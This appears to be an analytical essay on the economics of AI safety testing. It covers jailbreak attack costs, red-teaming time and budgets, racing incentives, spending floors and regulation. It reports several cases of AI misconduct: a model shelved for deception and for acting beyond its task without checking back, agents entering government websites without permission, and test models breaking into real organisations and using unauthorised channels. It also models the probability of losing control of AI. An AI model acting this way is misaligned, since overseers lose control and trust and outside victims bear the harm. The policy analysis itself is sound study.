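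A developer should therefore put more of its search into areas where its model is well ahead of anything an attacker could use instead. A month spent protecting an ability that no other model has may prevent a good deal of harm, but if an open-weight model already gives the same help, attackers will mostly switch to that model.

The developer with the weakest safeguards is in a different position, because attackers have no cheaper model to switch to. If Grok had been as hard to break as Claude in July 2026, the lowest average price of an attack among the four models would have risen from $58 to $278, the average for Gemini. Raising it further would have required Google to act as well. Neither xAI nor Google would have needed a large budget to discover the problem, because the average costs imply that FAR.AI's random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Fixing what the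 search found would cost more, but Timm and colleagues say that other developers already use defences against these kinds of attack and have described them publicly.

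## What developers spend now, and why society might want more or less

FAR.AI's searches of Grok and Gemini, at a few thousand dollars each, are among the few whose cost is public. No leading developer seems to publish what it spends on testing before release, or what share of its staff and computing goes to it. Going by public figures, a day of delay can cost a large developer more than a day of testers and machines, so a company has a strong reason to keep its search short. Whether the search is too short for everybody else depends on who is harmed by the failures it misses and who loses from a delay.

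### Days, weeks and months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

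Outside testers made the same complaint in July 2026, when some told Axios that they had days to study a model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with a limit on requests. For example, if four teams equally shared a connection that accepted 1,000 requests an hour, each could send 30,000 requests in five days. By the rule of three, a team that found no failures in those requests could not rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000. Four weeks of testing would lower that limit to 1 in 56,000.

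Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give outside testers access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. This makes it hard for testers to demand more time.

OpenAI changed course soon afterwards, slowing Astra's release because of what it found on 7 August about the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over hacking risks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), besides the two-week pause in some of its training, the company put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

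Even so, GPT-6 Astra went to its first outside users in early September, less than four weeks after the finding. GPT-4 had six months, but calendar time exaggerates the change because OpenAI can now run automated attackers around the clock, and people who have tested one model have a head start on the next. Releases also come much closer together. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two more models later that month and had planned another for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On that schedule, a developer can give testers six months only if testing starts during training and continues across versions.

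### The sums that are public

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough guess at the direct cost of a search. It ran automated attackers on GPT-5.6 for more than 700,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million at an assumed $2 to $3 an hour. Its 5,000 hours of biological safeguard testing, spread over three campaigns, would cost $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. These sums leave out permanent staff and the training of GPT-Red, which probably cost far more.

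Governments pay for some testing too. The UK's science department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and plans to cut that by 9 per cent, to £60 million a year, until 2029/30. The money covers all the Institute's work, including research.

The Institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less funding. U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million, which is a maximum, since the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ is "up to $10,000,000". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*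 (2026) described CAISI as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The figure was widely reported, but it has little to do with testing budgets. The monitors watch models during training, testing and tool use, and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. Because they catch failures as they happen, they are closer to what earlier sections call fast repair than to search. The figure is also not a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, since much of the company's work is not monitored. Monitoring does make some tests more expensive, because OpenAI now requires it for evaluations of its stronger models with tools. A test that used $100,000 of computing would cost about $120,000 with monitoring. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in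 *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

An outsider can't work out from this how much a developer spent on testing any one model or how many days each team had. Government testing is not much more open. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the text.

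### What a day of delay costs OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or $137 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 1 per cent, each day of delay costs the company about $1.4 million in sales. That is about the same as the lower estimate of the cost of all 700,000 hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6.

The 1 per cent is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the worked example, a day of search cost $200,000. The table adds the lost sales to that sum and shows the best length of search for two sizes of harm:

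| Revenue that the release would add | Lost sales per day | Best search if an escaped failure costs $500,000 | Best search if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.14 million | 40 days | 86 days |
| 1% | $1.4 million | 9 days | 55 days |
| 5% | $6.8 million | None | 25 days |

The last column is probably more accurate for a company with OpenAI's reach, since one failure can affect many people. Lost sales also overstate the loss from a delay, because a company that serves fewer customers uses less computing. But a customer who leaves for a rival during the delay may never come back.

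An outsider who hears that a longer search would be too expensive should therefore ask how much revenue the new model is expected to add to what the current one already earns. It may add very little if it is a small improvement on a model that is only a few weeks old.

### Harm that falls on other people

A company compares the cost of another day of testing with the harm it would suffer itself through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. But when a criminal uses its model to rob a third party, most of the harm falls on the victim. Economists call this a negative externality, and liability and insurance are two ways to make the company pay for part of it.

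If the developer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the $500,000 harm from each escaped failure, its best search length falls from 50 days to between four and five, and it releases the model with 80 failures instead of eight. The shorter search saves the company about $5.6 million, counting its own share of the harm, but costs everyone else about $32 million.

A company also has little reason to consider how its discoveries would help other companies' users. If a jailbreak works on its product and on three rival products with equally many users, finding it is worth four times as much to society as to the company's own customers, but the company earns nothing from the benefit to its rivals' users.

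### Racing

Competition adds to the pressure to release early. If a developer delays a model and customers buy a similar one from a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. So a developer in a crowded market counts the lost sales as a cost of delay, even though some of that money just goes to its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all of them. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and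 AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even if winning is a bad bet. Suppose ten companies are racing for a prize worth $100 billion, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe that wipes out the prize and costs every company $400 billion. The winner loses $50 billion on average. But a company that drops out still has an expected loss of $120 billion, because the other nine carry on. Staying in gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to $113 billion. All ten therefore race, although each would be better off if none did.

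In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI riskier depends on the number of companies. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers then put some of the money into safety. If that is right, a subsidy for testing might help in a market of three companies but be wasted in a market of ten.

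The model covers all safety spending, not just testing, and a catastrophe that hits everybody. It applies much less to a failure like the deleted files on Matt Shumer's Mac, which did not hurt OpenAI's rivals and may even have won them customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, harm to others, and the contest for first place. A monopolist would still have the first two, so it could still search too little.

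Self-interest can also slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two companies that both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. When neither company is ahead and their technology is only a little beyond what is known to be safe, both may pause without any government telling them to. When the technology is further beyond what is known to be safe, they race. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can, the companies may still race because each expects the other to.

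Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a company can gain by committing to go slowly, since its competitors should then slow down too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not follow, but OpenAI could end its pause whenever it liked, so the pause was not the kind of commitment the model requires.

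### Quality that buyers cannot see

Competition would reward careful testing if customers could recognise it. A company that spends $10 million searching for failures and one that spends $100,000 can both announce that experts have red-teamed their models extensively. If buyers can't tell the two searches apart, the extra $9.9 million earns the first company no additional sales.

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter for the German economic research institute ZEW, traces part of the problem to the lack of a clear goal. Without one, nobody can say when a model has had enough testing. Developers also choose how to reward their testers and can report only the results that flatter them.

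They propose measuring how much money or tester skill it takes to make a model misbehave in a particular kind of use. The results would resemble FAR.AI's price list. An independent organiser would recruit the red-teamers, and separate validators would assess the results so that nobody would judge their own findings. Pay would rise with the harm a failure could do and with its novelty. Rewarding novelty would discourage testers from submitting the same trick in new words.

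The developer would pay for all this, as companies pay for financial audits. Rehse and colleagues expect that to improve the developer's own testing too, since it avoids paying a reward for each failure it finds first. But the effect depends heavily on the size of the reward. In the earlier example, the company bears $50,000 of the cost of a $500,000 failure. If the outside team catches half of the failures the company misses, each miss costs society $250,000 on average, of which the company bears $25,000. For a miss to cost the company as much as it costs society, the reward would have to be about $450,000 per failure. A $15,000 reward, the most that Anthropic has offered in some of its bounties, would add only $7,500 to the company's expected cost of a miss.

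A well-known weakness of auditing is that auditors may be lenient with clients they want to keep. Under the brief, the organiser is meant to be independent, but the developer commissions it. The scheme would be safer if someone else chose the organiser.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes give up sales because of what a test finds. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at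 working without human help. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 1 per cent to revenue, each month without it costs OpenAI about $41 million in sales.

OpenAI's customers would have noticed these failures. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its task and report truthfully what it did. A developer therefore has a good commercial reason to search for such failures, especially since its largest customers have the most to lose from them. The developer has less reason to search for failures that mainly hurt people who aren't its customers, and the GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence about those.

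OpenAI was also under other pressures that week. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had entered government websites without permission. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a new product to sell, and the delay hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year after the last release.

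### What users lose by waiting

A longer search also delays people's access to a useful model. The debate over drug approval shows how easy it is to overlook this kind of loss. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then tightened the rules, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rules harmed patients more by keeping good drugs from them than they helped by keeping bad ones off the market. Critics say regulators are too cautious because the public can see the victims of a harmful drug, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

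The comparison with drugs fits AI only in part. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment has no alternative, whereas someone waiting for GPT-6.1 can still use GPT-6 and misses only the improvement. A bad drug also mostly harms patients who hoped to benefit from it, while AI-assisted extortion harms people who weren't seeking any benefit from the model. Both differences are reasons to test AI models for longer, at least for misuse. The case for releasing sooner is stronger when a model does something new and valuable, such as finding security flaws that older models miss.

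As with ordinary software, a day of delay may also cost society more than it costs the company. Under the stopping rule, the company searches too little if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the cost of delay, and too much if its share of the harm is larger. In the worked example, the difference comes out as follows:

| Harm to everyone, as a multiple of harm to the company | Cost of a day to everyone, as a multiple of the company's cost | Society's best search compared with the company's |
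|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 46 days longer |
| 10 | 3 | 24 days longer |
| 2 | 3 | 8 days shorter |
| 1 | 3 | 22 days shorter |

The first two rows fairly represent serious misuse, where strangers bear nearly all the harm. The last two could apply to failures that annoy customers and embarrass the company, such as a chatbot being rude or getting a sum wrong. The same developer could search too long for embarrassing answers and not long enough for dangerous ones.

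Society can also get more search without a longer delay before release if the developer takes the extra computing from its other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources. Taking it from customers gives them worse service now but leaves the dates of new models unchanged. Taking it from research on stronger models delays both those models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers.

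In Gan's main scenario, taking computing for safety research from customers sacrifices less than taking it from other research if customers could use more than 63.5 per cent of the computing once the safety research is finished. But according to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. When other research gets that much computing, a small cut delays progress very little, so taking it from there sacrifices less. Gan is writing about safety research over 18 months of very fast progress, and the risks in the model are assumptions. Still, a developer that says it can't spare chips for testers should be able to explain how it is using them.

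### Tests that do harm

Testing itself harmed outsiders in 2026, when models taking hacking tests at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some idea of why. The test behind that incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another through unauthorised channels. The models rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked on it.

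So a test can become more dangerous as it produces less information. After a model has failed at a task for hours, the tester is unlikely to learn much more about its ability, and the model may by then be looking for a way around the rules. The tester would lose little information by limiting the model's effort on each task or giving it a way to report that it is stuck.

A developer should include the expected harm from a test in the daily cost of testing. If each day carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break-in that does $100 million of damage, the expected harm adds $100,000 a day, and the best search in the worked example drops from 50 days to 42. But a company that bears only a tenth of the damage will add only $10,000 a day and stop barely a day early. This externality, which makes companies search too little for misuse, can also make them run too many dangerous tests.

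Better containment makes such tests safer but slows research. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it later wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. That order makes sense if the tests are worth running, because each day testers wait for a secure place to work either delays the release or shortens the search.

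## Rules that fix a share of compute, a sum or a number of days

A company that bears only part of the harm from its failures will tend to stop searching too early. A government could respond with a spending floor, a rule that sets the minimum money, computing or time a developer must put into testing. Microsoft's minimum numbers of fuzzing inputs worked much the same way, although the company set them for itself.

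Even an inaccurate floor can help. In the worked example, a company that bears a tenth of the harm stops searching after four or five days, when 50 would be best for society. The search and the escaped failures then cost society about $41 million in total. A 100-day floor, though twice as long as it should be, would still cut that total to about $20 million. The harder problems are that one floor has to fit models that differ widely in how dangerous they are, and that a developer can meet it without searching seriously.

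### A share of training compute

The easiest minimum to write down would require a developer to use at least, say, 1 per cent as much computing for testing as it used to train the model. Developers know how long their chips run, and Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one. Larger training runs usually produce more capable models and would automatically require more computing for testing, so legislators wouldn't have to keep revising the figure.

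Someone would still have to check how companies used their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data, then publish totals by purpose for auditors to verify. They argue that a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to evade them. They want to limit research on stronger models, which in their example would fall from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. An error of 6 per cent matters little for a cut that large, but if it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, auditors could not reliably tell whether the company had met a 1 per cent floor for testing.

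Training compute is also only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. And if a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, the required testing also halves, although the model is as dangerous as before.

A developer could use up the required computing on tests that find nothing, by rerunning old prompts or by setting an automated attacker on a model that has already learned to resist it, as GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist GPT-Red. A more honest developer could break the same rule by testing more efficiently. Angell and colleagues' method of measuring rare failures needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, so a developer that adopted it would have to find another use for the computing it saved. The 5,000 hours that testers spent on OpenAI's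 biological safeguards would hardly count toward the requirement, because that work mostly took expert time rather than computing.

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. That would satisfy a 1 per cent floor for a training run costing up to $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or $210 million at $3. For a $1 billion run, the company would need five to seven times as many GPU-hours. If the logarithmic curve holds, the extra attacks would find about as many new failures as the previous two or three doublings did, which could be a worthwhile number or close to zero.

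### Two developers under the same floor

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $50 million. A 1 per cent floor requires $10 million of testing from the first and $500,000 from the second, even if the second model is more dangerous.

The table puts both into the worked example. Each case has 100 hidden failures, and searching costs $200,000 a day. An escaped failure from the second model does twice as much harm as one from the first. The third row shows another $50 million model, but its failures do little harm.

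| Training run | Extra cost of an escaped failure | 1 per cent floor | Best search budget | Expected harm left if the developer spends only the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $50 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $13 million | $88 million |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 | $4 million |

The floor happens to be right for the first developer. Under the same floor, the second developer could stop searching after two and a half days, with 88 failures still in its model. The second developer's best budget is about 26 per cent of its training cost, and a floor of 26 per cent would require the first developer to spend about $260 million.

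A fixed sum of $10 million would work much better for the second model, preventing about $80 million of harm for an extra $9.5 million. But the third developer would also have to spend $10 million. That is $9 million more than it should spend, and the extra would prevent less than $4 million of harm. The sum would be a fifth of what either small developer spent on training, so a harmless start-up might not release its model.

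A sum of money has some advantages over a share of compute, because an accountant can check it from invoices and payrolls and it counts expert testers as well as chips. But a developer could inflate the figure by charging its engineers' existing salaries to testing or overpaying a friendly firm for an easy test. The definition of testing would also matter a lot. OpenAI's monitors use about a fifth as much compute as the work they monitor, so if monitoring counted as testing, the company could meet a low minimum many times over without any extra search for failures.

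A fixed sum doesn't guarantee enough time either. With enough machines and testers, a developer could spend $10 million over a weekend, leaving no time to repair the failures it found and attack the repaired model again.

### Shares meant for safety research

Many proposals for a fixed share concern safety research, which develops methods that should make later models less likely to fail, whereas testing looks for failures in one model. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then to making superintelligent AI safe. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026, according to Gan's figures.

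More recent proposals attach conditions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers tentative ideas for slowing AI development by law. According to Gan, these included minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research done in the open. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the blogger ptd (2026), would apply a 25 per cent share once models score 205 on an index of ability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. That may show how much an industry can bear, but it is very little evidence of how much additional AI safety research would achieve.

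Gan has the most developed model of such a share. It follows one lab for 18 months, during which its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI is

λ = [h + k·(dF/dt)]·e^(−S)

Here F is the AI's capability, h is the danger of each month spent at the present level, k is the danger of each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, half the lab's computing goes to research on stronger models, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. The probability of catastrophe is then 75 per cent.

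If a regulator takes extra safety compute from research on stronger models instead of from customers, safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives, but exposure to the danger at each capability level also lasts longer. Halving the share of compute for research on stronger models would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months.

In Gan's main case, customers give up services worth about 2.1 months of their average use over the period, and the regulator directs more of the extra computing to safety early on. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Using the computing early works better because knowledge gained in the first months lowers the danger in all the later ones. Also letting the regulator cut research on stronger models lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

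Extra computing has strongly diminishing returns in the model. The same sacrifice by customers would allow a constant safety share of about 15 per cent instead of 5, but the lab would learn only about 36 per cent faster. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no computing of its own, and that quadrupling the computing only doubles the other half.

The fall from 75 to 51 per cent is the result of a calibration, not a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40 per cent. If safety research is less productive than that, the fall would be smaller. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same kind of policy reduces it to 14 per cent.

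The result also doesn't carry over to testing. In Gan's main case, safety knowledge never goes out of date and protects every later model, whereas a list of failures is mostly useful for the model in which they were found. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its computing, and admits that safety research is hard to tell apart from research on stronger models. Testing can be hard to classify too. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an auditor would have to decide whether the computing used to generate those attacks counted as testing, safety research or ordinary training.

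### Sixty days, or fourteen

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, outlined a possible law for the most advanced AI companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that helps to build AI. A company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially (passage quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

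Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) also reports the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates from modelling that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would slow development by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

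Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is weaker support than it looks.

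As worded, the wait does not require the company to test the model, though a separate principle in Amodei's outline does. The company can also sell the model during the wait. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, goes further and proposes that no model may help to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Users would then find many accidental failures while the company could still learn from them. But the 90 days would start at release, so each extra day of private testing would also delay the company's use of the model for research. That gives the company a new reason to release early, which is a bad incentive for a model that criminals could misuse.

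### Filing each version with an auditor

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that a developer use each new checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, only for safety testing for a fixed number of calendar days. The developer would save checkpoints regularly and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The wait would run from the day the hash is sent. It would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90.

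The wait comes before the developer's staff can use the model in their work, as well as before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued for safety rules that start this early, partly because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

The fingerprint makes the rule fairly easy to check. Changing the weights changes the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the model in use is the one that completed the wait. Wang also guards against a developer that improves its model in many steps, each too small to trigger the rule. Each new model is compared with the last one that completed a wait, so the small improvements add up until they trigger the rule. Developers may continue training a checkpoint during its wait. Wang chose not to forbid this, partly because a ban would lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

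The same precision penalizes repairs, because a repair that changes the weights produces a new checkpoint with a new hash and a new wait. Suppose testers find a moderate failure on day 9 of a 10-day wait. If the developer repairs it, it has to wait ten more days, but if it leaves the failure in, it can use the model the next day. Wang allows an auditor to release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, but only to deal with a specific incident. Wang also lists the option of counting the days from a sufficiently similar checkpoint. This would remove the penalty for small repairs, but somebody would have to judge what counts as similar.

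An auditor also has to know that the developer isn't secretly using the model on other machines. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even rules about time need verified accounts of how compute is used, because a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A developer could also classify ordinary research as safety testing, as it could under a rule that fixes a share of compute.

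### What a wait buys, and from whom

A developer can't shorten a fixed waiting period by spending more, so testers have time to attack a model, and to attack it again after engineers repair it. The wait also helps with failures that take time to appear, such as those Wang mentions in swarms of agents, long tasks and models with memory.

If the wait applies before release, it also makes search much cheaper for the developer. In the previous section, lost sales of $1.4 million a day cut the best length for OpenAI's search to nine days. During a 60-day wait, OpenAI loses those sales whether it tests or not, so an extra day of search costs only the $200,000 for testers and machines. Searching for 50 of the 60 days is then worthwhile. Competitors have to wait too, so fewer customers leave for a rival.

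A fixed wait works only if the company cares enough about the harm. A company that bears a tenth of the harm would still stop searching after four or five days and could leave the model unused for the other 55. The wait therefore solves the problem of delay but not that of harm to other people. Adding a minimum spend would help only if the money paid for real searching.

A wait is a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one. At $1.4 million a day, a 60-day wait would cost OpenAI about $82 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the company could sell older models in the meantime. A start-up that spends $2 million a month and has enough money for 18 months would spend $4 million during the wait, which is 11 per cent of its money, and it may have nothing else to sell. A large developer can also stagger its work, so that its staff train one model while another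 waits. Amodei and Wang both limit their rules to unusually capable models, which would spare most small companies.

### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

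The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires that testers have enough time to design, run and analyse their evaluations. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Staffing and computing budgets must be "adequate", with enough compute for long and repeated runs, but the appendix on evaluations gives no figure for either. Independent outside testers should also get adequate time and resources, although a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it can't find qualified testers. The chapter mentions €1 million, but as the budget of a type of attacker that the developer must consider when planning its security.

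Outside testers have often had less than 20 days with recent models. Miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, reports that METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks, among the longest periods for any recent model, and that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. An AI model researched the list and a person spot-checked it. It covers only releases with a published length of access, and all its entries predate the Commission's power to enforce the rules. Developers might also have given their own staff longer.

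The AI Act uses training compute only to decide who is covered. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that this would affect 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or to consider measures of ability as well. A floor set as a share of compute would also need updating, since the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

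California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. The law sets no minimum number of days, hours or dollars for testing, so a developer can comply by promising little and doing what it promised.

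New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million to determine who must publish a safety framework, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law seems to fix an amount of testing. An annual audit may catch a developer that skipped promised tests, but OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone, so the audit could come long after people had started using the model.

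## Rules tied to expected harm or to a tested result

A spending floor doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A government could instead make developers pay for the harm their models do, so that a more dangerous model justifies a bigger search. Or it could require a certain test result and let developers decide how much to spend.

### The 37 per cent rule

The best-known formula for a budget based on expected harm comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a company protecting information such as a customer list. If the company spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v and the expected loss is vL, where L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. Spending an extra z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the best budget is the z that minimises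 S(z, v)·L + z.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S. One is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. We can rewrite this as v·e^(−kz), with k = α ln(1/v). For any one company it is therefore an exponential curve like the one in the worked example, on which every dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk. The last dollar worth spending saves exactly one dollar, so kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, and the best budget is

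z* = ln(kvL)/k

If we write x for kvL and divide by the expected loss, the best budget as a share of that loss is

z*/(vL) = ln(x)/x

The best budget, as a share of what the failures would cost with no search, is highest when x equals e (about 2.72), where it is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. For the other family, v/(αz + 1)^β, the highest share is 25 per cent when β is 1 and rises towards 37 per cent as β grows. In the worked example, x is 12.5 and the best budget is $10 million, which is 20 per cent of the $50 million that the failures would cost with no search.

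Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every reasonable curve, and it doesn't. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* examines threats that a company can remove completely at a finite price. Under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, the best budget for such threats can reach almost 50 per cent of the expected loss. Without a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, it can come close to 100 per cent. Suppose, for example, that $45 million would remove all of a $50 million expected loss, with every dollar removing an equal amount of risk. The company should then spend the full $45 million.

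Baryshnikov and Lelarge later independently proved that the limit holds if no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, according to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023). A search that finds the easy failures first meets this condition. Building an automated attacker like OpenAI's GPT-Red doesn't, because the developer has to pay for its training before it finds anything.

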